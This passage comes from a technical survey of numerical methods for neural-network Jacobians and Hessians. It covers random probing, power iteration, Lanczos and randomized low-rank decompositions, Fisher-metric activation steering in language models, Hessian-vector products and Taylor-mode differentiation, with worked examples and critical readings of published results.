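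The recent uses are mostly in physics. Janvier and colleagues train a network to give the rate of change of a physical system, which a numerical solver then follows over time. Networks trained on very short stretches of a trajectory tend to blow up later, so Janvier and colleagues penalize the difference between the network's Jacobian and the true one. They use ten Gaussian probes at each point. A second version needs no knowledge of the true equations and compares derivatives only along the direction in which the system is moving. The table gives the error on long test trajectories:

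| System | Dimensions | No penalty | Random probes | Direction of motion | Longer training stretches, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two orbiting bodies | 4 | 4.9 × 10^15 | 0.010 | 264 | 0.017 |
| Rotating rigid body | 3 | 14,100 | 0.179 | 0.152 | 1.62 |
| Flame front | 256 | 4.8 × 10^14 | 850,000 | 3.59 | 2.91 |

The penalty clearly helps, but the first two systems don't really test random probing, since four or three one-hot JVPs would give the exact Jacobian with less work. On the flame front, where probing saves work, the random version reduced the error but didn't prevent all the blow-ups. Janvier and colleagues attribute this to the very large true Jacobian, which makes the penalty hard to tune.

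They also report that networks with stable trajectories match the true Jacobian better. For the flame front, they measured the mismatch with four probes and reported differences between networks of less than one part in ten million. Four probes are too few to detect differences that small unless every network was measured with the same probes, so the evidence for this claim comes from the two small systems.

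Nie and Suzuki use one random-sign vector v per training step to penalize sensitivity in networks that simulate fluids. Their formula writes the product as Jv, but the backward pass they describe computes J^T v, whose squared length has the same average. They vary the penalty's strength over space so the network can stay sensitive near shock waves and damp errors elsewhere. In a one-dimensional test with shocks, the error after 200 steps was 14.9 percent, compared with 20.3 percent for a uniform penalty and 25.0 percent for no penalty.

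In Nie and Suzuki's two-dimensional test, the network simulated flow past a cylinder at a lower viscosity than any it had trained on. Training on five-step sequences gave a relative error of 0.707 without the penalty and 0.106 with it. Training on ten-step sequences without the penalty reduced the error only to 0.374 and took more time and memory. The full method took 24 percent more time and 16 percent more memory than plain five-step training, although Nie and Suzuki describe the probe's overhead as virtually negligible. Some of the increase may come from the part of the network that sets the penalty's strength.

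### What the average hides

The trace adds up the squared stretch over all directions, so it doesn't show how the stretch is distributed. Take two classifiers with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 outputs. The first, as in the earlier example, stretches one direction by a factor of 100 and doesn't respond to the rest. The second stretches 1,000 directions by a factor of 3.16 each. Both have a trace of 10,000 and a Frobenius norm of 100. The mean squared stretch, which is the trace divided by the number of inputs, is 0.066 for both. But a step of length 0.1 can change the first network's scores by up to 10, compared with only 0.32 for the second.

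These two networks are the extremes of a general bound on the largest singular value:

‖J‖_F / √(rank of J) ≤ largest singular value ≤ ‖J‖_F

Making the Frobenius norm small therefore guarantees that the worst-case sensitivity is small, which is why the norm works as a penalty. It is much less useful for measuring the worst case, because at a rank of 1,000 the upper and lower bounds it gives differ by a factor of about 32.

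For Gaussian probes, the variance of the individual results is 2‖G‖_F², so together with the mean it gives an estimate of r. The standard deviation is 141 percent of the mean in the first network and 4.5 percent in the second, and twenty probes are enough to make this difference obvious. Once r is known, the largest eigenvalue of G must lie between trace/r and trace/√r. For the second network, this lowers the upper bound on the largest singular value from 100 to 17.8, while the lower bound stays at 3.16. For the first network, both bounds equal 100, so the value is known exactly. The bounds don't identify the direction in which either network stretches its input most.

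### Random probes and the whole Jacobian

It is tempting to use the same random products to reconstruct J itself. Take a d × d Jacobian between two hidden states. Since v v^T averages to the identity matrix, the mean of the matrices (Jv)v^T over k probes is an unbiased estimate of J. Its error is large, however. For Gaussian probes,

relative error in the Frobenius norm = √((d + 1)/k) ≈ √(d/k)

The reason is that random vectors are not exactly perpendicular. Each estimated column picks up a small share, about 1/√k, of each of the other d − 1 columns, and together these shares can outweigh the column itself. With one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, there is no such mixing. For d = 4,096, assuming that all columns are about equally large:

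| Products at one input | Error from averaging random probes | Error from one-hot products, with missing columns set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 200% | 87% |
| 4,096 | 100% | 0 |
| 409,600 | 10% | 0 |

With 1,024 matrix-vector products, estimating the whole matrix by averaging random probes would give a larger error than setting every entry to zero. With 4,096 random products, the squared Frobenius norm could be estimated to within about 2 percent even in the worst case, because it is a single number, while the matrix has 16.8 million entries.

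A program can avoid the mixing by solving for the matrix that best fits all the products instead of averaging them. With 4,096 random probes, this recovers J up to rounding error, but one-hot products do the same without the extra linear algebra. With fewer probes, the fit recovers only the response to directions in their span. For k random probes, the typical error is √(1 − k/d), the same as for k one-hot products.

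## Finding the most sensitive directions and keeping only those

Random probes measure a network's overall sensitivity but don't find the direction in which it is greatest. A program can find that direction by using the result of each metric-vector product as the input to the next. Each multiplication by G lengthens the vector's components along the most sensitive directions most, so almost any starting vector turns towards them. The program can then keep only the leading directions, which replaces G's n² entries with a few dozen vectors.

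### Power iteration

The simplest method works with one vector at a time:

1. Draw a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute Gv. The number v^T G v is the current estimate of the largest eigenvalue.
3. Scale Gv to length 1, use it as the new v, and go back to step 2.

In the first worked example, G has rows (10, 8) and (8, 10) and eigenvalues 18 and 2. Starting from (1, 0), the estimates of the largest eigenvalue are 10, 17.8 and 17.998. Each product multiplies the part of v along (1, 1) by 18 and the part along (1, −1) by 2, so the second part shrinks ninefold relative to the first. In general, the unwanted part shrinks by the ratio λ_2/λ_1 of the two largest eigenvalues, and the error of the eigenvalue estimate shrinks by the square of that ratio.

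Power iteration started at (1, −1) would stay there and give 2 at every step. The starting vector must therefore be random, for the same reason that the probes in a trace estimate must be. According to Epperly and colleagues, no known deterministic method is nearly as fast as power iteration with a random start.

Each iteration takes one metric-vector product, and the program holds only v and Gv. For the 1,024-token prompt with 4.2 million input numbers, that is 34 MB plus the activations. But convergence is slow when the top eigenvalues are close together. If λ_2/λ_1 is 0.9, shrinking the unwanted part of v a thousandfold takes 66 products. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (Martinsson and Tropp, 2020) explains that the eigenvalue estimate is still reliable, because a mixture of nearly tied directions has nearly the right eigenvalue. The direction, however, depends partly on the random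 starting vector, so a published "most sensitive direction" means little unless the second eigenvalue is clearly smaller.

Some papers search for the worst direction by gradient ascent on the length of Jv. Cui, Yan and colleagues point out that this is closely related to power iteration, since the gradient of that length is Gv divided by the length of Jv. Ascent adds the gradient to v instead of replacing v with it. In the worked example, ascent with a step size of 1 shrinks the unwanted part about 3.6-fold per step near the solution, while power iteration shrinks it ninefold with the same number of passes.

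### The Lanczos method

Power iteration throws away every vector but the last. The Lanczos method keeps them and finds the best combination:

1. Draw a random unit vector q_1.
2. Compute w = G q_i and record a_i, the dot product of w with q_i.
3. Subtract from w its parts along q_i and q_(i−1). Record the remaining length as b_i, and scale the remainder to length 1 to get q_(i+1).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k vectors.
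5. Build the k × k matrix with the numbers a_i on its diagonal and b_i next to it. Its largest eigenvalues approximate those of G, and its eigenvectors give the weights for combining the q vectors into directions.

The Lanczos method needs far fewer products than power iteration when the eigenvalues are close. With λ_2/λ_1 = 0.9, the standard bound guarantees the same thousandfold reduction after about 13 products instead of 66. In the worst case, reaching a relative error of ε in the largest eigenvalue takes a number of products proportional to 1/ε with power iteration and 1/√ε with the Lanczos method.

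Rounding gradually makes the q vectors less perpendicular, which can produce false copies of an eigenvalue. The usual remedy is to subtract from each new vector its parts along all earlier ones in step 3, which requires keeping the earlier vectors even if only the eigenvalue matters. Thirteen vectors for the long prompt take 218 MB. When M is the identity, the program can run either method on J J^T instead, with vectors of 16 KB each, and recover the input direction at the end with one backward pass.

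Cui, Yan and colleagues compared Lanczos with power iteration by using each to compute a penalty while training image classifiers. Both methods took the same time per iteration, and 16 iterations raised the time for one pass through the CIFAR-10 data from 60 to 291 seconds. When they penalized the 3,072 by 3,072 input Hessian, accuracy under attack was 38.5 percent with Lanczos and 34.8 percent with power iteration. They attribute the gap to power iteration not having converged, although accuracy is only indirect evidence of that. The two methods tied when they penalized the Jacobian, but that Jacobian has only ten rows, and computing it exactly would have taken less work than 16 iterations of either method.

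### Randomized low-rank decomposition

To find many directions at once, a program can multiply G by a whole set of random vectors. Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, analysed this approach, which uses p more vectors than the k directions it aims to find. For G it works as follows:

1. Draw k + p random Gaussian vectors and multiply each by G.
2. Find k + p perpendicular unit vectors that span the results. Call the matrix with these columns Q.
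3. Multiply G by each column of Q and form the small matrix T = Q^T G Q.
4. Find the eigenvectors of T, multiply them by Q, and keep the k with the largest eigenvalues.

With k = 50 and p = 20, this takes 140 metric-vector products. The 70 columns of Q take up about 1.2 GB for the long prompt, or 1.1 MB if the input is a single hidden state of width 4,096.

The extra p vectors make the method reliable without further iterations. If λ_j is the j-th eigenvalue of G, no matrix of rank k can approximate G with an error below λ_(k+1), where the error is the largest stretch of the difference. Halko and colleagues prove that projecting G onto the span from step 2 has an average error of at most

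(1 + √(k/(p − 1))) λ_(k+1) + (e√(k + p)/p) × √(λ_(k+1)² + λ_(k+2)² + …)

For k = 50 and p = 20, the constants are 2.62 and 1.14:

average error ≤ 2.62 λ_51 + 1.14 √(λ_51² + λ_52² + …)

If each eigenvalue after the 50th is half the one before, this bound is at most 3.9 times the best possible error. If the eigenvalues after the 50th are all equal, the bound for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix rises to 75 times the best possible error. A second, looser bound replaces the constants 2.62 and 1.14 with about 33 and 3.2. The error exceeds it with a probability of at most about 1 in 80 million.

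Step 3 can double the error, because it projects G from both sides. For a matrix without negative eigenvalues, such as G, Halko and colleagues describe a better use of the same products, the Nyström approximation:

G ≈ (GQ)(Q^T G Q)^(−1)(GQ)^T

If Q is the single vector (1, 0) in the worked example, GQ is (10, 8). The two-sided projection keeps only the 10 in the top left corner and has an error of 14.4. The Nyström approximation has rows (10, 8) and (8, 6.4) and an error of 3.6. The best rank-1 approximation has an error of 2. Tropp and Webber count the Nyström approach and block Krylov methods among the main advances in the field in *Randomized algorithms for low-rank matrix approximation* (2023).

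Block Krylov methods combine the Lanczos idea with sets of random vectors. They multiply a block of random vectors by the matrix repeatedly and keep every result. *Does block size matter in randomized block Krylov low-rank approximation?* (Chen, Epperly and colleagues, 2025) proves that about k/√ε matrix-vector products, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to get within a factor of 1 + ε of the best rank-k error for every block size from 1 to k. In its test on a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix with k = 200, the smallest blocks needed the fewest products, but blocks of 20 finished soonest because hardware multiplies vectors faster in groups. For a network, larger blocks should help most with short prompts, as with any other batching of passes.

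| Method | Result | Products | Vectors held | Memory for them, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | top direction, λ_2/λ_1 = 0.9 | 66 | 2 | 34 MB |
| Lanczos | top direction, λ_2/λ_1 = 0.9 | 13 | 13 | 218 MB |
| Randomized, 50 + 20 | 50 directions | 140, in two batches | 70 | 1.2 GB |

At three passes per product, 140 products take about 17 seconds on the accelerator assumed earlier, compared with nearly three minutes for the exact Jacobian.

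### What a truncated metric can't do

A rank-50 approximation keeps the 50 largest eigenvalues of G and replaces the rest with zero. This can discard more stretching than the size of those eigenvalues suggests, because each eigenvalue is the square of a stretching factor. A direction whose eigenvalue is 1 percent of the largest is still stretched 10 percent as much as the most stretched direction.

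The approximation also can't identify the directions that don't affect the network's prediction. At a hidden state of width 4,096, the truncated metric assigns zero length to all 4,046 dimensions outside the top 50, whether they have no effect or just one too weak to make the cut. Finding the directions with no effect would require testing each candidate with a separate product.

Inverses suffer most, because an inverse gives the most weight to the smallest eigenvalues. Suppose that someone wants to raise x_1 in the worked example by a fixed amount while changing the outputs as little as possible. In this problem, the best step is proportional to G^(−1)q with q = (1, 0):

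| Metric used to choose the step | Step | Squared output change |
|---|---|---|
| None (move along q) | (1, 0) | 10 |
| Exact G | (1, −0.8) | 3.6 |
| G cut to its top eigenvector | (1, 1) | 36 |
| Same cut, with 2 added to every eigenvalue | (1, −0.82) | 3.6 |

The truncated metric does worse than no metric because the only direction it keeps is the most sensitive one. Adding a regularizing constant α to every eigenvalue fixes this by giving each discarded direction the eigenvalue α, so the inverse includes those directions again. The fix worked so well here because α happened to equal the discarded eigenvalue. It also requires solving in the full space, since a solution restricted to the kept directions would still be (1, 1) for any α.

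### Steering with a rank-50 metric

FishBack, Wang and colleagues' steering method, solves the same kind of problem in language models. It changes a hidden state to make one form of a verb more likely relative to another, such as "runs" relative to "run", while changing other predictions as little as possible. Here q = J^T β, where β is the direction in the last hidden state that separates the two forms, and G is the softmax Fisher version of the pullback metric. The best small step is again proportional to G^(−1)q.

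On GPT-2 Small, with a width of 768, Wang and colleagues compute the Jacobian exactly and recompute it at every step. They describe the whole metric as exact, although their settings cut the softmax Fisher matrix to the 5,000 most probable tokens out of about 50,000. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they approximate it:

1. Keep the 1,000 most probable tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. The softmax Fisher matrix then has a factor of 1,000 by 4,096 numbers, which takes 16 MB.
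2. Compute each Jv with a central finite difference with a step of 10^−4, because the fused kernels don't support forward mode. Multiply by the Fisher matrix, then run one backward pass to get Gv.
3. Run the randomized decomposition with rank 50 and 20 extra vectors, which takes 140 products.
4. Solve for the steering direction inside the resulting subspace, with α set to the median positive eigenvalue.
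5. Take up to 30 steps, updating q and the probabilities each time but keeping the original Jacobian.

They tested three verb changes. Each method had to bring the probability of the new form to 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the two forms' combined probability. They measured the KL divergence among all the unrelated tokens. The table shows the median ratio of each method's divergence to FishBack's, so values above 1 mean FishBack's divergence was lower. The first five rows are existing steering methods. The results for the larger models exclude the deepest of the three layers tested.

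| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Best of these five in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| FishBack with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row matters most here because it isolates the metric's contribution. The metric clearly helped, but on Llama-3-8B, moving along q alone caused less disturbance in about 30 percent of cases. The comparisons also cover only cases in which both methods reached the target. On Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached 68 to 75 percent of targets, depending on the layer, while the version without the metric reached 23 to 36 percent.

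At the deepest layer tested, three quarters of the way through each large model, the advantage mostly disappeared. Only 1 of 18 comparisons on Llama-3-8B and 2 of 18 on Qwen3-8B were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the metric is less uneven at those layers, so correcting for it helps less.

Their rule for applying the solved direction may also contribute. On the large models, they adjust the direction so that its cosine with q is 0.5. The rule is meant to guarantee progress when the solved direction is nearly perpendicular to q, but the median cosine on these models before this adjustment was between 0.68 and 0.87, so the rule usually turned the step further away from q.

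Forcing the cosine to 0.5 does harm roughly when the solved direction's cosine exceeds 0.76. The step is a fixed part along q plus t times the perpendicular part of the solved direction, so t = 0 is the step along q alone, which uses no metric. If the solved direction is optimal, the predicted output change is a parabola in t with its lowest point at t = 1, so any t above 2 is worse than using no metric. Forcing the cosine to 0.5 makes t larger than 2 when the solved direction's cosine is above 0.76, and the medians at the two deepest layers were 0.82 and 0.87. The threshold is only approximate because the regularizing term makes larger values of t less harmful. Qwen3-8B's middle layer also had a median of 0.76 but showed a clear advantage.

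### Testing the approximation

Wang and colleagues estimate that the decomposition takes roughly 280 forward-pass equivalents. But they also say that each product takes two forward passes and one backward pass, so 140 products take 420 passes, 50 percent more than their estimate. The 30 steps add about two passes each, which brings the total for a case to around 480. These passes run through only the layers above the hidden state.

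The measured totals were 10.8 GPU-hours for 450 cases on Llama-3-8B (86 seconds per case) and 30.8 GPU-hours for 900 cases on Qwen3-8B (123 seconds per case). GPT-2 Small took longer, at 188 seconds per case, because its runs computed exact Jacobians at every step. On the large models, the passes themselves account for little of the time. For a 100-token prompt, 480 full passes through an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 2 seconds on the accelerator assumed earlier. Searching for step sizes, locating the exact point where each target is reached and running short prompts inefficiently could account for much of the rest.

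The approximation also saves less computation than it appears to when compared with the full Jacobian. After the cut to 1,000 tokens, G depends on J only through the vectors J^T w_i, where w_i is the output-matrix row for token i. Each vector takes one backward pass, so about 1,000 passes give this G exactly. These passes need no finite differences, and the program can reuse the vectors with new weights when the probabilities change. The randomized method cuts the number of passes by a factor of only 2.4. Another option is to find the 140 strongest directions of the softmax Fisher matrix, which takes no passes, and run one backward pass for each. This would take a third as many passes as the randomized method, but could miss a direction that has little Fisher weight but that the Jacobian stretches strongly.

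The finite differences are the least certain part. Wang and colleagues give the truncation error and report that the products repeat to machine precision. But rounding is the larger risk with a step this small, and repeatability doesn't rule it out, because the same program on the same hardware usually makes the same rounding errors. In the earlier bfloat16 example, the smallest step would lose the first output's derivative on every run.

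The rounding error depends on the number format, which Wang and colleagues don't state. By the rule given earlier, if outputs and derivatives are similar in size, a step of 10^−4 gives an error of about 0.06 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, the error would be about 39 times as large as the derivative, and most coordinates of the hidden state would not change at all. If the final hidden state is 100 times as long as Jv, the 32-bit error rises to 6 percent. Wang and colleagues give 48 GB as the practical minimum memory for the large models. The weights alone take 32 GB in 32-bit numbers and 16 GB in 16-bit ones, so 32-bit arithmetic seems more likely, but this is only a guess.

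Wang and colleagues report that recomputing the decomposition at every step, instead of keeping the Jacobian frozen, took about 30 times as much computation and was less accurate, because the noise in each new estimate outweighed the benefit of an up-to-date Jacobian. If so, the estimates vary noticeably between random draws, even though reusing the same draw gives the same result, which is another reason for caution. Their method uses the less accurate two-sided projection, so the Nyström formula would probably reduce this noise without extra products.

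The choice of α also makes the steering direction depend on the rank. On GPT-2 Small, α is the median of the full spectrum, which decays by more than six orders of magnitude within a few hundred directions. On the large models, α is the median of only the few dozen eigenvalues kept, so it is much larger relative to the whole spectrum. Keeping 100 directions instead of 50 would lower α and change the solution, even if the first 50 were exact.

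Wang and colleagues call the resulting bias controlled and prove that it is at most α/(m(m + α)) times the length of q, where m is the smallest positive eigenvalue. But this bound doesn't show that the bias is small. Since α is the median, it can't be smaller than m, so the bound is at least half the greatest length the exact solution could have, which is 1/m times the length of q. The regularizing term leaves the strongest directions nearly unchanged, halves the weight of a direction whose eigenvalue equals α, and largely removes differences among weaker ones.

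### Is 50 directions enough?

Wang and colleagues justify the rank of 50 with the effective rank of G. To compute it, they scale the eigenvalues of G to sum to one, take their entropy and exponentiate it. A matrix with r equal nonzero eigenvalues therefore has an effective rank of r.

| Model | Layers | Median effective rank | Spectrum used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3, 6, 9, 11 | 18, 29, 117, 131 | all 768 eigenvalues |
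| Llama-3-8B | 8, 16, 24 | 4.3, 5.6, 4.5 | top 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6, 18, 27 | 3.2, 4.5, 6.1 | top 50 |

The values for the large models look far below 50, but no calculation on 50 eigenvalues could have given more than 50. On GPT-2 Small, the only model with full spectra, the effective rank was above 50 at two of the four layers. A made-up spectrum shows how misleading the restriction can be. Suppose that G has five eigenvalues of 1 and 994 of 0.004, the most that a cut to 1,000 tokens allows:

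| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Trace divided by the largest eigenvalue | 9 |
| Squared trace divided by the sum of squared eigenvalues | 16 |
| Entropy formula, top 50 eigenvalues only | 6.3 |
| Entropy formula, all eigenvalues | 104 |
| Directions needed for 90 percent of the trace | 775 |

The top 50 directions would miss 42 percent of the trace, although their own effective rank is 6.3.

The measured condition numbers are better evidence. The condition number here is the ratio of the largest to the smallest retained eigenvalue. It is 250 in the made-up spectrum, but its medians in the large models ranged from 2,900 to 120,000. After the cut to 1,000 tokens, at most 949 nonzero eigenvalues remain outside the top 50, and none can be larger than the 50th. At Llama-3-8B's layer 8, where the ratio is 12,000, they therefore add up to at most 8 percent of the largest eigenvalue. By the same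 calculation, the missing share of the trace is below 1 percent at Qwen3-8B's layer 6 and below 25 percent at its layer 27. These limits assume that the 50th computed eigenvalue is accurate. Randomized projection tends to underestimate the weaker eigenvalues, so the true shares could be larger. The 50 directions probably still hold most of the trace, but that is not strong evidence that an inverse would be accurate.

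The independent test of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 medium, however, seems to be evidence against keeping only a few directions. Its averaged Jacobians needed between 562 and 858 of their 1,024 dimensions to reach 90 percent of the spectral variance, the sum of the squared singular values. According to the test's report, these matrices are essentially full-rank and leave little room for compression.

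Both results can be true because they describe different matrices. FishBack's metric weights the output by the softmax Fisher matrix. If three tokens had all the probability, that matrix would have rank 2, and G could have no higher rank even if the Jacobian stretched all 4,096 directions equally. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose prompts close to this case, keeping only positions where the three most probable tokens were all forms of the tested verbs and together had a probability of at least 70 percent. Their effective ranks may not hold for ordinary text, where many more tokens are often plausible.

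Averaging can have the opposite effect and flatten the spectrum, as in the earlier example from Ostrow and colleagues. The design of transformer layers strengthens this effect. Each layer adds its result to the hidden state it receives, so every Jacobian between hidden states at the same position contains an identity matrix, which stretches all directions equally and isn't removed by averaging.

The apparent rank also depends on how it is measured. In the GPT-2 medium test, the strongest directions had about ten times the gain of the part that carries the hidden state forward. Suppose that a few of a matrix's 1,024 singular values are 10 and the rest are 1. With 6 large values, it takes 863 directions to reach 90 percent of the spectral variance, and with 36 it takes 566, close to the measured range. Another measure, the squared trace of J^T J divided by the sum of its squared eigenvalues,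 is only 43 with 6 large values and 58 with 36. Papers using different measures could therefore describe such a matrix as nearly full-rank or as having an effective rank of about 50.

To separate these effects, we would have to compute J^T J and the Fisher-weighted G on the same prompts, before and after averaging. On GPT-2 Small, 768 backward passes per prompt would be enough to compute both exactly.

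## Measuring curvature with second derivatives

The pullback metric G uses only first derivatives. Measuring how the response bends requires second derivatives, which are far more numerous because every output has its own n × n Hessian. For the language model with a 1,024-token prompt, the Hessian of one coordinate of the last hidden state takes 70 TB, as much as G, and the Hessians of all 4,096 coordinates take 288 PB. Even a map between two hidden states of width 4,096 has 275 GB of second derivatives, compared with a 67 MB Jacobian. Symmetry only halves the storage for second derivatives, so in practice people compute Hessian-vector products and averages instead.

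### Hessian-vector products

If H is the Hessian of one output, Hv is the rate at which that output's gradient changes as the input moves along v. A forward and a backward pass compute the gradient, and forward-mode automatic differentiation can then differentiate that calculation along v. *Rod Flow* (2026) explains this method, called forward-over-reverse, and notes that its computation grows only linearly with the number of variables.

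The two-layer network from the earlier example shows the steps. Its first output is x_1² + x_2², so the Hessian has 2s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At the input (2, 1), with v = (1, 0):

| Stage | Value | Its change along v | Gradient (read upwards) | Its change along v (read upwards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (4, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Sum and difference | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
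| Half the square | (4.5, 0.5) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| First output | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The curvature comes from the squaring step, where the backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient (1, 1) by the slopes (3, 1). These slopes change by (1, 1) as the input moves. The top right entry, (2, 0), is the Hessian-vector product Hv.

Computing a gradient takes two passes through the network. Computing how that gradient changes along v, which gives a Hessian-vector product, takes about four. It also doubles the memory, because the program stores each activation and its change along v. For the 1,024-token prompt, one product takes about 0.16 seconds on the accelerator assumed earlier.

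Pearlmutter's 1994 algorithm reaches the same result by computing the output's change along v and then taking the gradient of that number. *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (2026) finds that, for a chain of layers, the algorithm's running time grows linearly with depth. Nesting one backward pass inside another also works, but Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stochastic Taylor Derivative Estimator* that each extra backward pass doubles the length of the calculation. If a fused kernel can't be differentiated twice, the program can compute ordinary gradients at x + hv and x − hv and divide their difference by 2h, which also takes four passes.

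Computing the whole Hessian of one output takes n Hessian-vector products, one per column, unless many entries are known to be zero. *Colour me shocked* (2026) exploits such zeros in neural networks that predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms. Each atom interacts only with its neighbours, so Griewank's method of recovering several columns at once works well, and the time grows only linearly with the number of atoms. This method doesn't help with language models, because attention lets any two tokens in the prompt interact.

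### Taylor mode

A Hessian-vector product describes one output. Taylor mode instead computes the second derivative of every output along one direction, in one extended forward pass. It carries three vectors through each operation h:

- the value, h(x)
- the first derivative, h′(x) x_1
- the second derivative, h″(x)[x_1, x_1] + h′(x) x_2

Here x_1 and x_2 are the first and second derivatives from the previous operation. At the input, x_1 is v and x_2 is zero. In the example, they are (1, 1) and (0, 0) after the sum and difference, (3, 1) and (1, 1) after the squaring step, and (4, 2) and (2, 2) at the output. Both outputs therefore have a second derivative of 2 along v. The method takes roughly as much arithmetic as three forward passes, and the program doesn't need to store activations.

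Which method is more efficient depends on the question. For the 224-by-224 classifier, one Hessian-vector product gives 150,528 numbers about one class score, while one Taylor pass gives one number about each of the 1,000 scores. Taylor passes can also recover mixed derivatives by combining the results for u, v and u + v, but computing all the classifier's second derivatives this way would take about 11 billion passes, compared with 150 million Hessian-vector products.

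A finite difference gives the same numbers as a Taylor pass from three forward runs:

[f(x + hv) − 2f(x) + f(x − hv)] / h²

A central second difference works with any kernel, but it is more sensitive to rounding than a first difference because it divides by h², the square of the step size. If f and its derivatives along v all equal 1, the best step size in 32-bit arithmetic is 0.041, and the error is about 0.03 percent. In bfloat16, the best step size is 0.66 and the error is 7 percent. Taking differences of gradients is more accurate because it keeps about two thirds of the digits instead of half.

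Much of the recent work on Taylor mode comes from physics, where many equations involve the Laplacian, the trace of the Hessian. Computing it exactly means adding up the second derivatives along all n coordinate directions, and standard Taylor mode carries 1 + 2n vectors to do so. Dangel, Zeinhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation*, use the fact that x_2 enters the rules only linearly. Their program adds the x_2 vectors of all directions together and carries only the sum, which leaves n + 2 vectors. They timed it on a five-layer network with 50 inputs:

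| Per input point | Nested Hessian-vector products | Standard Taylor mode | Collapsed Taylor mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.61 ms | 0.60 ms | 0.33 ms |
| Memory to evaluate | 2.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB | 1.5 MiB |
| Memory to train through it | 4.4 MiB | 5.5 MiB | 3.6 MiB |

Taylor mode alone barely reduced the running time here, but collapsing nearly halved it, about the reduction expected from the number of vectors. With random directions in place of all coordinates, each direction took 24 milliseconds without Taylor mode, 24 with Taylor mode alone, and 13 with collapsing. The advantage grows with the order of the derivative. For an operator with fourth derivatives, also estimated from random directions, the time fell from 44 to 5.1 milliseconds.

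Shi and colleagues sample a few directions at random in each training step, and report a speed-up of more than a thousand times. Most of it comes from better software. The table gives training steps per second on one of their test equations:

| Method | 1,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nested backward passes, PyTorch | 3.7 | 0.23 |
| Nested backward passes, JAX | 37 | out of memory |
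| Nested backward passes, JAX, in parallel | 845 | 29 |
| Taylor mode, JAX | 1,054 | 157 |

With 1,000 inputs, changing the library and running the directions in parallel made training 228 times faster, and Taylor mode added only another 25 percent. With 100,000 inputs, Taylor mode was 5.4 times faster than the best alternative and used less than a quarter of the memory. With a million inputs, it was the only method that fitted on a 40 GB card. These tests used networks that solve differential equations, not transformers. Taylor mode also needs a hand-written rule for each kind of operation, and Dangel and colleagues say their PyTorch version covers only a few.

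### One number for all the bending

The trace is a poor summary of curvature because a Hessian, unlike G, can have negative eigenvalues, which cancel positive ones. For example, the function x_1² − x_2² bends upwards in one direction and downwards in the other, so its Hessian has zero trace. The squared Frobenius norm avoids this cancellation because it sums the squares of the eigenvalues. As with the Jacobian, it equals the average squared length of Hv over random probes v.

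That still leaves one Hessian per output. When Jukić and Šnajder penalize the bending of hidden states in language models with up to 7 billion parameters, they use a random subset of output coordinates in each batch. (Their Hessian formula omits a scaling factor, as their Jacobian formula does. Here the missing factor is n.) A program can also draw random weights u for the outputs, with mean 0 and variance 1, and multiply the Hessian of the weighted sum by v:

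average of |(u_1 H_1 + … + u_m H_m) v|² = ‖H_1‖_F² + … + ‖H_m‖_F²

The cross terms average to zero, so every product covers all the outputs. In the first worked example, with f_1 = ½(x_1 + x_2)² and f_2 = ½(x_1 − x_2)², each Hessian has a squared norm of 4, and every choice of random signs gives exactly 8, the sum of the two. In a large network, individual results will vary, as they do for the Jacobian.

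### The Gauss–Newton split

Many published curvature measures use the Hessian of the loss, which mixes the bending of the network with the bending of the loss function. The two can be separated with the product rule. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is J^T g, where g holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. As the input moves, both factors change. The change in g contributes J^T H_L J, and the change in J contributes a weighted sum of the outputs' Hessians:

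Hessian of the loss = J^T H_L J + Σ g_k H_k

J^T H_L J is the Gauss–Newton term, and the sum contains all the network's own second derivatives. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) shows that the Gauss–Newton term is exactly the Hessian obtained by replacing the network with its linear approximation. Dropping the sum therefore discards all the bending of the network. If two networks have the same outputs and the same Jacobian at an input, their Gauss–Newton terms are equal there, even if one is flat and the other sharply curved.

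How large the dropped sum is depends on g. For cross-entropy, g is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, so the sum is small for a confident correct prediction and can be large for a confident mistake. If the outputs of the first worked example are logits, the first class has a probability of 98.2 percent, and the eigenvalues at (2, 1) are:

| Correct class | Gauss–Newton term | Dropped sum | Full Hessian |
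|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.353 and 0 | 0.036 and −0.036 | 0.326 and 0.027 |
| Second | 0.353 and 0 | 1.964 and −1.964 | 2.285 and −1.931 |

The Gauss–Newton term doesn't depend on the label. If the second class is correct, the term misses a strong downward bend and most of the upward one. If we draw the label from the model's predictions, the two dropped sums average to zero, so the softmax Fisher version of G has no term for the network's bending.

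For a squared-error loss, *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) bounds the error from dropping the sum by the largest curvature of any output times the total absolute output error. In the earlier example with the target (4.5, 3.5), the bound is 2 × 3 = 6. Dropping the sum changed an eigenvalue from −4 to 2, a difference of 6, so the bound is exact in this case.

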